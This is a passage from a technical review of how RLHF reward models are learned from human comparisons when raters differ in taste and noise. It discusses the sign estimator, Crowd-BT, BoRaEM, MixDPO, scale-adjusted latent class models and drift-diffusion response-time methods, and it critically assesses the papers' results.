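Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, avoid the impossibility results by assuming that individual rewards for each answer are distributed symmetrically around the average. This means that for every person who likes an answer 2 points more than average, another likes it 2 points less. Econometricians' usual mixed logit, with normally distributed coefficients, satisfies this assumption.

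Under symmetry, the answer with the higher average reward wins more than half of its comparisons. The sign estimator therefore replaces the usual loss with one that counts how often the answer the model scores higher differs from the rater's choice, however large the score gap. With enough data, it ranks answers by average reward. If rewards are a weighted sum of features, it recovers the average weights up to a common multiplier, so the developer still has to set the scale against the KL penalty. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for many standard estimators.

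Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 synthetic personas, chosen from over 2,500 "digital twins" that Olivier Toubia and colleagues had compiled. Each twin was based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one chatbot answer to another in 43,834 pairs. Aouad and colleagues fitted reward weights to these probabilities and took the average weights as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 63° for a standard reward model and 41° for the sign estimator. The standard model ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator.

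The sign estimator also beat a method that tracks which choices came from the same persona and sorts the personas into two, three or five classes. The results are encouraging because the personas' tastes weren't symmetric. But the researchers gave every persona a noise scale of 1, so they counted a persona with more extreme probabilities as caring more. The "true" average depends on that assumption.

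The ranking guarantee can still hold when some raters are noisier than others. It holds if careful and careless raters have the same average reward for each answer and tastes are symmetric within each group. Most choices in each group then favour the answer with the higher average reward, so most choices overall do too. The guarantee fails if consistency is correlated with particular tastes, as in the 60/40 example. The sign estimator ranks B higher in that example because B wins 62% of the comparisons, even if the minority is only more consistent and A has the higher average reward.

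The sign estimator can also fail when raters are equally noisy. Aouad and colleagues criticize standard RLHF with an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. RLHF picks the first option, although the second has the higher average reward. The sign estimator would make the same mistake, because tastes aren't symmetric and the first option still wins just over half the comparisons.

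Aouad and colleagues also show that if the differences between answers' features are normally distributed, a reward model trained in the standard way learns a weighted average of raters' fitted coefficients, where each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices. Consistent raters therefore get less weight than they would in a plain average. They see this as a flaw that silences people with strong preferences. But if raters are consistent for another reason, such as having more time, their low noise inflates their fitted coefficients, and the lower weight partly corrects for this.

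### Counting people instead of adding rewards

One reply is that developers shouldn't add up rewards. A majority vote needs no common unit, because it uses only which answer each person prefers. It can also pick a different winner from the Borda count. In the first table, A is the Condorcet winner (it beats every other answer in a majority vote), but a standard reward model scores B higher.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward models rank a Condorcet winner first when each pair has a single label. But that label reflects only the rater who happened to judge the pair, so the winner in the data may differ from the winner among people. When several raters judge each pair, the researchers recommend replacing the labels with the majority's choice before training. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they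 beat.

Even with many labels per pair, the response chosen most often may not be the one most people prefer. In the 60/40 example, most people prefer A but most choices are for B, so careful raters still get extra weight. The Copeland rule, Nash learning and the sign estimator all rank B above A.

Counting people requires finding out which answer each rater prefers. That preference doesn't depend on the rater's noise scale, but finding it may take many judgments. If every rater judged the pair three times and then cast one vote for the answer they had chosen more often, B would still win, because over a third of the majority who prefer A would vote for B by mistake. A would win only with about 25 or more judgments per rater, and then narrowly. Asking each rater about the same pair 25 times is hardly practical, although a model of each rater's tastes could combine evidence from different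 pairs.

Majority voting also ignores how much people care. If the 40% have a reward gap of 3, choosing A hurts them far more than it helps the 60%. The students who need the Pell Grant would also lose a majority vote. Alipour and Goyal proved that the Copeland rule's distortion is at most 2D, the same limit as for the Borda count, and that it comes close to k in the worst case because the rule ignores margins of victory. This bound also assumes that all voters share one noise scale.

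There may not be a majority winner. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Another way to avoid comparing how strongly raters feel is to pick a rater at random and give the answer that person likes best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a rule that gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences. Alipour and Goyal show that the rule's worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a chatbot.

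## Fitting noise scales to raters in reward learning, 2013 to 2026

Noise causes problems even when all raters share one reward function. Suppose half the raters are careful, with a noise scale of s = 1, and half are noisy, with s = 4. The table shows both groups' pooled choices on four questions, each with two answers.

| True reward gap | Careful raters pick the better answer | Noisy raters pick it | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per unit of reward |
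|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 75% | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 2.76 | 0.34 |

A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns their log-odds, so it compresses large gaps more than small ones. Careful raters rarely err on large gaps, so nearly all the errors there come from noisy raters, and the pooled choices resemble theirs more as the gap grows. Multiplying every score by 1.8 would restore the gap of 2 but bring the gap of 4 back only to 3.2. No value of the KL coefficient can correct this, and the policy will move too little on the questions where the choice of answer matters most.

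The error takes another form when the gaps are between answers to the same question. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, the pooled log-odds are 1.11 for each of those pairs and 1.79 for A over C. Bradley-Terry scores can't match all three, because the first two gaps must add up to the third. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit puts adjacent answers 0.99 apart. It predicts that A beats B in 73% of comparisons instead of 75%, and likewise for B over C, while A beats C in 88% instead of 86%.

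Pooling also wastes data. When the gap is 2, a careful rater's choice provides about seven times as much statistical information about the gap as a noisy rater's. A developer who knew every rater's noise scale could estimate the gap just as precisely with 40% fewer comparisons.

### Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model

In 2013, Xi Chen and colleagues published Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from crowd workers' comparisons. It gives each rater a reliability η, and the chance that the rater picks A over B is

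η × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) × σ(r_B − r_A).

Each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability η and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A rater with η = 0.5 picks at random. Christiano and colleagues assume that every rater answers at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to setting η = 0.95.

Crowd-BT assumes that raters share the same tastes, but it isn't strictly a heteroskedastic logit, because η doesn't divide the reward gap. When the gap is 2, a rater with noise scale s = 4 and a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.66 both pick the better answer 62% of the time. When the gap is 12, the rater with the noise scale picks it 95% of the time, but the Crowd-BT rater picks it only 66% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who click without reading, while a noise scale suits raters who miss subtle differences but notice obvious ones.

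In 2020, Tao Jin and colleagues proposed a heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model, which is a heteroskedastic logit with a separate noise scale, s_n, for every rater. The chance that rater n picks A over B is σ(c_n × (r_A − r_B)), where c_n = 1/s_n is the rater's consistency. They also proposed a version with normally distributed errors, and fitted both versions by alternating between small improvements to the rewards and to the consistencies.

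### BoRaEM

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the same logit model with a faster algorithm called BoRaEM. The likelihood is hard to maximize directly because the rewards and consistencies multiply each other. BoRaEM uses an identity that rewrites the logistic function as an average of bell-shaped curves, each with its own hidden width. If the widths were known, the log-likelihood would be quadratic in the rewards for fixed consistencies, and vice versa, so each set could be solved exactly given the other.

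The algorithm starts with every reward at 0 and every consistency at 0.8, and repeats these steps:

1. For each comparison, multiply the rater's current consistency by the current reward gap between the chosen and rejected items to get g, and calculate κ = tanh(g/2)/(2g), or 1/4 if g is 0. This is the expected value of the hidden variable.
2. Holding the rewards fixed, set each rater's consistency to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the gap between the chosen and rejected items. If the rater chose the item with the lower current reward, d is negative.
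3. Holding the consistencies fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Alternate between this step and the previous one a few times.
4. Shift the rewards so that they average 0, divide them by their root mean square, and multiply the consistencies by the same number.

The last step sets the unit by dividing the rewards by their spread across items. This makes the scores easy to combine with a penalty, but the unit depends on the set of items and doesn't measure how much anyone cares about them. The sign of the rewards also has to be assumed, because reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's consistency leaves the likelihood unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether most raters favour the better items or the worse ones.

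For a rater who judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better item in eight, repeating the first two steps leads to a consistency of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%. BoRaEM also adds a prior that pulls consistencies towards 0, which lowers the estimate to 0.90. If the rater gets 80 out of 100 right, the estimate with the prior is 1.31. The prior therefore makes raters who have judged few pairs look more like random clickers and reduces the weight of their choices.

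Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of the algorithm comes close to the best available update, but only for rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. With rewards in that range and consistencies of at most 1, no rater would pick the better item more than 55% of the time, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

The table gives the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly in two datasets with known answers. Workers judged which of two people looked older in one dataset and which of two passages was harder to read in the other.

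| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per rater, on average | 61 | 19 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

The improvement on faces is only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the data collectors had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. BoRaEM's clearest advantage there is speed, since it took 7 seconds, compared with 83 for the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model.

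Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the raters. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and both of Jin and colleagues' models held up best, while plain Bradley-Terry deteriorated substantially. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, the pooled rate falls to 67% when random clickers make up 44% of the pool, and to 53% when saboteurs do, which leaves very little signal in a limited sample.

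Estimating rater consistency can also reduce accuracy. In simulations without saboteurs, plain Bradley-Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM when there were few comparisons, because BoRaEM had to estimate hundreds of extra parameters.

BoRaEM gives each item its own reward, so it can't score an answer that no rater has seen and isn't yet a reward model for chatbots. Shejole and colleagues leave to future work a version that learns from the items' features.

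### Consistency that depends on the rater's background

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, fitted a heteroskedastic logit to chatbot answers. Their reward is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers that a small language model, OPT-1.3B, uses to represent a question and answer. Consistency depends on x, a list of the rater's characteristics:

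P(A over B) = σ(c(x) × (r_A − r_B)), where c(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + …

The coefficient on the first characteristic is 1, which sets the unit of consistency. Without the exponential that econometricians use, c(x) can be negative, which would mean a rater tends to prefer worse answers.

The training algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and the consistency coefficients, as Jin and colleagues' does. The loss is convex in either set when the other is held fixed, so it has no misleading local minima, but it isn't convex in both together. The convergence proof therefore assumes that the algorithm starts close enough to the right answer.

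The data came from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored several chatbots' answers. Liu and colleagues took the first exchange of each conversation and turned the scores into 42,306 pairs, about 28 per person. Relative to the baseline groups, consistency was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, 0.16 higher for people in the United States and only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English. It was 0.08 lower for people who weren't sure whether they had used a language model directly.

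Liu and colleagues interpret these figures as differences in rationality or expertise. But older people might be as noisy as younger people and care more about which answer they get. The figures could also reflect differences in taste, since the model has only one reward function and anyone whose preferences differ from it will look inconsistent.

The confidence intervals look too narrow. For people aged 55 to 64, the interval runs from 0.277 to 0.289. A choice between answers with a reward gap of d adds at most d²/4 to the information about this coefficient. An interval this narrow would require a typical gap above 3 even if all 42,306 pairs had come from this age group, but the two examples in the paper have gaps of 0.02 and 1.5. Larger gaps in the training data could be a sign of overfitting. The intervals also treat the pairs as independent, although one person's scores for four answers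 produce six pairs. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time, but those models had five parameters, not thousands.

The paper's main application is a cautious form of best-of-n selection, which picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest score. The cautious version did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by 2% or less, according to a separate, larger reward model. Both methods used the model with varying rater consistency, so the results support using lower bounds but don't show whether modelling consistency helped.

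The bounds also apply to single answers, whereas choices give information about the gap between two answers' scores. Liu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in a gap by adding the two answers' variances, reasoning that different language models wrote the answers. But the uncertainty comes from the reward model, which scores both answers, and errors that affect both scores equally cancel in the gap. In a trial comparison of two chatbots on 805 prompts, one chatbot's significant wins outnumbered its losses by only six.

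### Careful raters who look noisy

When workers judge a person's age from a photograph, there is a right answer, so a worker who often disagrees with the others is probably careless. But a worker who often disagrees about which chatbot answer is better may just have different preferences.

Suppose 80% of raters care only about accuracy and 20% care only about warmth, but equally strongly. All have a noise scale of 1, the two features vary independently, and the reward gaps are small. A plain Bradley-Terry model would give warmth a quarter of the weight it gives accuracy. If a model instead fits one reward function and a separate consistency for each rater, its best fit gives warmth no weight and the minority a consistency of 0, as if they had chosen at random.

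If 70% of raters like short answers and 30% like long ones, the model fits a negative consistency to the minority. Each of their votes for a long answer then counts as evidence that short answers are better, so the resulting scores favour short answers as strongly as if every rater had preferred them.

This weakness affects BoRaEM and the heterogeneous Bradley-Terry model directly. It affects Crowd-BT in much the same way, except that a reliability below 0.5 takes the place of a negative consistency. In Liu and colleagues' model, it arises when a person's characteristics predict their tastes. For example, Americans could appear more rational than others only because the shared reward function fits their tastes better.

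### Rewards on a different scale for every user

Personalized reward models don't assume that users share the same tastes, but they have the scale problem in another form. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder that converts a few of a user's comparisons into a list of numbers, z, summarizing the user's tastes. The reward model then scores an answer based on z. The two are trained to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty for summaries that stray far from a standard distribution, as is usual for a variational autoencoder.

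Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards of vastly different sizes. This caused trouble when they trained one policy to serve all users, because users with large rewards could dominate the training. As an illustration, they note that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, but both gaps are 50, so the example shows only that the zero is arbitrary. The sizes probably varied because the simulated users never made mistakes. Larger gaps therefore always fitted their choices better, and the size of each user's rewards depended on how far training had gone.

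Their solution replaces an answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data. This average is the answer's Borda count for a single user, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user's fitted rewards for A, B and C are 3.3, 1.1 and 0. The average probability of being chosen over the other two options is 0.93 for A and 0.14 for C, a difference of 0.79. For a second user whose fitted rewards are ten times as large, the difference is 1, so converting rewards to average probabilities reduces a tenfold difference in scale to about 27%. Noise still affects the result, since the difference is 0.53 for a third user who matches the first but has twice the noise. The conversion also makes strong preferences look alike, because once a user is nearly certain to choose A over C, caring more about the difference can hardly raise A's score.

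The method captures differences in taste. In one test, simulated users preferred either the more helpful or the more honest of two answers, and the researchers removed pairs on which the users agreed. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 2 predicted 47% of choices correctly, about the same as guessing, and the personalized one predicted 76%. In simulated robot tasks, converting rewards to probabilities improved the trained policies. This improvement shows that the conversion makes training easier, but it can't show that a given reward means the same thing for different users.

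Some applications don't need a common unit. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) personalize a chatbot by blending several models, each trained for one quality such as accuracy or clarity. They estimate how much weight a user gives each quality and require the weights to add up to 1. A separate temperature accounts for how consistently the user chooses. A user with fitted coefficients of 2 and 1 and another with coefficients of 1 and 0.5 both get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so they get the same blend and differ only in temperature. The developer must, however, list the qualities in advance and assume that nobody dislikes any of them.

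### MixDPO as a scaled logit

*MixDPO* adapts the scaled logit, in which everyone has the same tastes and a random multiplier varies between people. DPO's loss for a comparison is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the policy's margin. MixDPO replaces it with

−log E[σ(βΔ)],

where E is an average over a distribution of β that the method learns along with the policy. One version uses a lognormal distribution and approximates the average with 16 random draws. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. Training takes 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal version and 10% longer with the gamma version.

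The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| | PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| MixDPO, lognormal | 59.6% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MixDPO, gamma | 62.3% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 54.9% |

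The paper's headline result is the gamma version's gain of 11.2 points on PRISM. A second table, which covers more settings, shows a gain of only 5.3 points, from 58.7% for DPO to 64.0% for the gamma version. It also includes versions that average over a fixed distribution of β instead of learning it. On PRISM with Pythia, the fixed lognormal version scored 63.5% and the learned one 61.0%, while the fixed gamma version scored 49.7% and the learned one 64.0%. Learning the distribution therefore doesn't consistently help.

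*MixDPO* also presents the variance of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH, whose raters judged only helpfulness and harmlessness, and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which both have diverse raters. This interpretation is open to doubt for several reasons.

The loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so halving every β and doubling every margin leaves the loss unchanged but cuts the variance of β to a quarter. The mean of β also ended up lower on Anthropic HH, so the lower variance may partly reflect a change in scale. Dividing the standard deviation of β by its mean would remove the effect of scale.

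MixDPO also doesn't track raters. A mixed logit draws one multiplier for each person and applies it to all of that person's choices, so a person who chooses consistently across many comparisons provides evidence that people differ. MixDPO averages over β separately for each comparison, which yields only a curve that turns a margin into a probability. Identical raters with a different error distribution could produce the same curve.

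Even the shape of the curve is hard to learn from separate pairs. In the table that opens this section, raters choose the better answer 75% of the time on one question and 86% on another. A policy with margins of 2 and 4 fits these rates exactly if β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.25, but a policy with margins of 1.8 and 2.9 also fits them equally well if β is always 0.625, the average of those two values. Comparisons among three or more answers to one question could help, because the margins would have to add up. Without them, the estimated variance of β depends on what the policy can represent and how long it is trained.

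The same example weakens another of the paper's findings, because a varying β requires larger margins to match the same choices. On PRISM, MixDPO produced larger margins than DPO for people of different ages, genders and levels of education, which the paper interprets as better preservation of their preferences. But the margins could grow without the policy predicting anyone's preferences better.

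*MixDPO* reports that its method reduces to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. If so, the gamma version should have roughly matched DPO on Anthropic HH, the paper's example of uniform preferences, but it did 11 points worse with one language model and 17 points worse with the other.

### A SALC model for RLHF

None of these methods sorts raters into taste classes and noise classes at once, as the scale-adjusted latent class model (SALC) does. Adapting SALC to reward modelling would be straightforward. The network would have one output for each taste class, so that r_c(q, y) is the reward of answer y to question q for class c. The likelihood of rater n's choices would be

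L_n = Σ_c Σ_k π_c(u_n) ρ_k(z_n) Π_t σ([r_c(q_t, chosen) − r_c(q_t, rejected)] / s_k).

This is the earlier SALC likelihood, except that the class shares, π_c and ρ_k, depend on the rater and the rewards come from the network. The characteristics u_n, such as religion or profession, might predict taste, and z_n might predict carelessness. Training could use the EM algorithm, updating the network instead of refitting the coefficients. With Liu and colleagues' 2,048 features, three taste classes would need 6,144 reward weights.

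Like any latent class model, this one needs several choices from each rater, so the data must record which rater made each choice. Raters should also judge some of the same pairs. Otherwise, a group could look noisy because its members happened to get pairs that the reward model handles badly.

Few public datasets meet these requirements. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used two that have several human judgments of each pair, MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2, and notes that such datasets are rare. The table compares these two with PRISM and Anthropic HH.

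| Dataset | Identifies raters | Raters | Several raters per pair | Possible predictors of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Yes | 227 | Yes | Expert status, stated confidence |
| PRISM | Yes | 1,500 | No, people rated answers to their own questions | English fluency, familiarity with language models |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Unknown | Yes | None |
| Anthropic HH | No | About 115 | No | None |

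MultiPref comes closest, with 10,461 pairs. Even two judgments per pair would give an average of 92 per rater, which should be enough to recognize most careless raters, although some people judged very few pairs. PRISM has more people with more varied tastes, but its 28 pairs per person come from a smaller number of scores, so they contain less information than 28 separate choices.

Huang and colleagues' own method assumes that each pair has a true label (A, B or a tie) and uses rater identifiers to estimate how often each rater gives each label when each is true. Unlike Crowd-BT, it does not account for the size of the reward gap, so a rater who is assigned many close pairs can look unreliable. It then drops apparent ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. On MultiPref with Llama 3, this raised DPO's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from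 43.7% to 46.6%. Using the estimated labels without the weights gave 45.4%, while using the weights with ordinary majority labels gave 42.5%, so most of the benefit came from better labels and from removing doubtful pairs. HelpSteer2 lacks rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first for a pair as one rater, everyone listed second as another, and so on. A SALC model fitted with these substitute identifiers would classify list positions instead of individual raters.

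With suitable data, a SALC model should correct the compression of large gaps, since it would estimate all rewards in the unit of one noise class. It would also give careful raters' choices more weight. A heteroskedastic logit can do both, but it cannot put raters in separate taste classes. In the example with accuracy and warmth, a SALC model could put the 20% in their own taste class instead of treating them as random clickers.

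A SALC model would still not show which group cares more. In the earlier 60/40 example, it would find two taste classes. Because it assumes that both contain the same mix of noise classes, it would attribute the minority's larger log-odds to stronger preferences, even if the minority's ratings were only more consistent.

A large reward model can partly memorize its training comparisons, including the careless ones, which makes raters look more consistent than they are. This problem is rare in econometric models with a dozen coefficients, but developers of reward models should estimate noise scales from comparisons held out of training.

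Before collecting the extra data that a SALC model needs, a developer can train an ordinary reward model, freeze it, and fit a logit to each group's held-out choices, with the difference in scores as the only variable. If the coefficient is 1 for specialists and 0.5 for crowd workers, the crowd workers' choices respond half as strongly to the scores. The crowd workers may be noisier, care less, or want something that the scores don't capture. To help detect the third possibility, the developer can train a separate output for each group and check whether the score gaps between responses are proportional across groups, as in the Swait-Louviere test. If they are, one noise scale per group is enough, and a SALC model is worth the extra data only if tastes or consistency also vary within the groups.

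## Measurements that add what choices lack, 2018 to 2026

Raters' choices alone do not determine the unit of reward, however well a model sorts the raters into classes. Researchers have therefore begun to use other information, such as how long a rater takes, whether an answer meets a fixed standard, how strong the rater says a preference is, and whether the rater gives the same reply twice. Each of these can help separate preference strength from noise, but only if some aspect of the measurement means the same thing for every rater.

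### What a slow choice reveals

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as simple as judging which of two numbers is larger. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) used this pattern to infer preferences without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

Without such an assumption, choices don't even show which answer has the higher reward. Suppose a rater perceives a gap of 1 in favour of A 75% of the time and a gap of 5 in favour of B the other 25%. The rater usually picks A, but the average gap is 0.5 in favour of B. The logit excludes this case by assuming the noise is symmetric.

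Response times would reveal the problem, because the choices of B come from large gaps and would be quick. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger perceived gap leads to a faster choice. They prove that A's reward is at least as high as B's if, for every time limit, the rater chooses A within that limit at least as often as B. The choices made within a time limit are those with a perceived gap above some size. The condition therefore means that gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average gap can't favour B. The condition fails in the example because all the fastest choices are for B.

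If larger gaps lead to faster choices, the condition always holds for the preferred answer in data from a logit, a probit or any other model with symmetric noise. A researcher who trusts the logit therefore loses nothing by using the condition.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also be used to rank gaps by size. Suppose a rater picks C over A with probability p, and the average perceived gap is m. By symmetry, the perceived gap exceeds 2m as often as it falls below zero, which is 1 − p of the time. The (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for choices of C, which is the 33rd percentile when p is 75%, is therefore the time the rater takes when the perceived gap is exactly 2m. If this time is longer for C over A than for C over B, then C's lead over A is smaller, so the rater prefers A to B. This works even if the rater never compares A with B directly.

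The same percentile could be used to compare two raters, but only if both take the same time to judge a gap of a given size. Otherwise a slow reader would appear to have weak preferences.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, gives an exact relationship between choices and response times. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better answer at an average rate v, with random fluctuations. The rater picks A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, b, and picks B when it reaches −b. A rater with a higher boundary waits for more evidence.

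The drift v represents the reward gap, and the chance of picking A is σ(2bv). Choices therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model with a fitted gap of 2bv, and the noise scale s equals 1/(2b). Choices identify only the product 2bv, so a cautious rater with a weak preference can make the same choices as a hasty rater with a strong one.

The average response time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² when v is zero. It depends on b and v differently from the choice probability, so the two equations can be solved together for b and v. The table shows four raters, and its third column gives the size of the fluctuations in the evidence, which researchers usually fix at a constant, such as 1.

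| Rater | Drift | Fluctuations | Boundary | Picks A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Cares half as much | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.91 |
| Half as cautious | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Noisier evidence, twice as cautious | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 75% | 0.91 |

Response times distinguish the second rater from the third. Both pick A 75% of the time, but the one who cares less takes four times as long.

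However, the second and fourth raters have the same choices and the same response times. Dividing the drift, the fluctuations and the boundary by the same number doesn't change either one. Setting the fluctuations to 1 is therefore a convention, like setting s = 1 in the logit, and the drift is still measured in units of noise. The model can separate caution from drift, but a higher drift can mean either that the rater cares more or that they see the difference more clearly. For example, a specialist who quickly understands two technical answers will have a high drift even if the choice hardly matters to them.

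Recorded response times also include time spent reading. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that researchers often treat this delay as constant for images, but that for language it may depend on the text. A rater who spends a minute on two long answers may spend only a few seconds of it choosing between them.

### Average preferences from anonymous raters

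*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to anonymous raters who make one choice each. The raters can have any mix of drifts within a bounded range, but they must all share one boundary. The aim is to estimate the average drift, and so the average reward gap. A reward model trained on pooled choices generally fails to recover this gap because it follows the Borda count.

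If the boundary b is known, the method estimates the rater's drift from each choice as w(t) for a choice of A and −w(t) for a choice of B, where t is the response time. For fast choices, w(t) is approximately b/t − 1/b. With b = 1, w(t) is 3.0 at t = 0.25, 1.0 at t = 0.5, 0.16 at t = 1, and less than 0.01 at t = 2. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many raters approaches the average drift. Echenique and colleagues prove that w is the only smooth function that gives the right answer for every possible drift.

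The method estimates the boundary b from the fastest responses. It averages exp(−λt) over all raters, where t is response time and λ is large enough that slow responses contribute almost nothing. As λ grows, the negative logarithm of this average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b. The drifts affect how common fast responses are, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as λ grows. Combining the estimates for λ and 4λ cancels most of the remaining error.

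In the earlier 60/40 example, the majority prefers A with log-odds of 0.4 and the minority prefers B with log-odds of 3. If everyone has a boundary of 1, the drifts are 0.2 towards A and 1.5 towards B. The average drift is 0.48 towards B, which corresponds to a fitted gap of 0.96. This is the correct average if the minority cares more. The minority would also answer faster, in 0.60 units of time rather than 0.99. If the minority were only more cautious, with a drift of 0.2 and a boundary of 7.5, they would take about 34 times as long as the majority. Response times could therefore show which explanation is right.

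The estimator can't use this, because it assumes a common boundary. When boundaries differ, one observation per rater isn't enough to learn each rater's boundary. An appendix to the paper proves that the basic boundary estimate then converges to the lowest boundary in the population. If the minority were only more cautious, the method would use b = 1 for everyone and give the minority's slow choices almost no weight. The method would estimate an average drift of 0.12 towards A instead of the true 0.04. If the cautious group were the majority, the estimate would favour the wrong answer.

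Echenique and colleagues point out that the error is small if the boundaries are close together. They also note that developers can estimate separate boundaries for observed groups, such as raters who use different interfaces. As with noise covariates in a heteroskedastic logit, this removes only the differences that the groups capture.

They also show that with unlimited data, a policy that maximizes the estimated average reward has a distortion of 1, meaning that it loses no average reward. Choices alone can't guarantee this, because in Gölz and colleagues' worst case every pair of answers is tied. Response times break the tie because the few raters who care strongly decide quickly. But assuming a common boundary is equivalent to assuming a common noise scale, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, so the new result relies on the same assumption that made raters comparable in the old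 one.

In simulations with a boundary of 1.25, the error of a Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as the sample grew, even though the estimate used the true boundary. The error of the response-time estimate kept falling, and having to estimate the boundary made only a moderate difference.

The researchers also used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, treated the average of the fits as the truth, and tried to recover it from anonymous subsamples. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate pointed about 4° away from that average, and the pooled Bradley-Terry estimate pointed 6° to 7° away.

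This result shows that response times can reduce the distortion from pooling different tastes, although the improvement here is small. It doesn't show that the method measures preference strength. Each person's Bradley-Terry coefficients are already divided by that person's noise scale, so the target gives more weight to consistent people.

### Fewer comparisons

Sawarni and colleagues use response times to learn a reward function from fewer comparisons, assuming that all raters share the same one. With a boundary of 1, the drift equals the average choice (counting A as 1 and B as −1) divided by the average response time. If raters almost always pick A, their choices hardly show whether the reward gap is large or very large, but their response times still do.

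For a single pair, the paper's formulas imply that adding response times gives the same precision with 18% fewer comparisons if raters pick A 75% of the time. If they pick A 90% of the time, it takes half as many comparisons, and at 99% about a tenth as many.

Training on this ratio directly would be fragile, because an error in the predicted response time would carry over into the reward. Sawarni and colleagues therefore start with rough estimates of the reward gap, r₀, and the average time, t₀, and train the final reward gap r to minimize the average of

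(Y − (T − t₀) × r₀ − r × t₀)²,

where Y is the choice and T is the observed time. The correction term makes small errors in r₀ and t₀ nearly cancel. The researchers tested the method on random reward functions and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. Its errors were smaller than those of ordinary training, but the team simulated every choice and response time in the experiments from the drift-diffusion model. The results show how useful response times would be if people behaved exactly as the model says.

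If the boundary is unknown, the method learns v/b instead of v, which matters when raters differ in caution. In the table above, the rater who is half as cautious as the baseline has half the baseline's gap when it is fitted to choices alone, but twice the baseline's v/b. Hasty raters therefore seem to care less than the baseline if an analyst uses only choices, but more if the analyst uses v/b.

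### Ranking one rater's choices by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It never compares speed between raters. The method assumes only that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it needs no formula for how long a choice should take.

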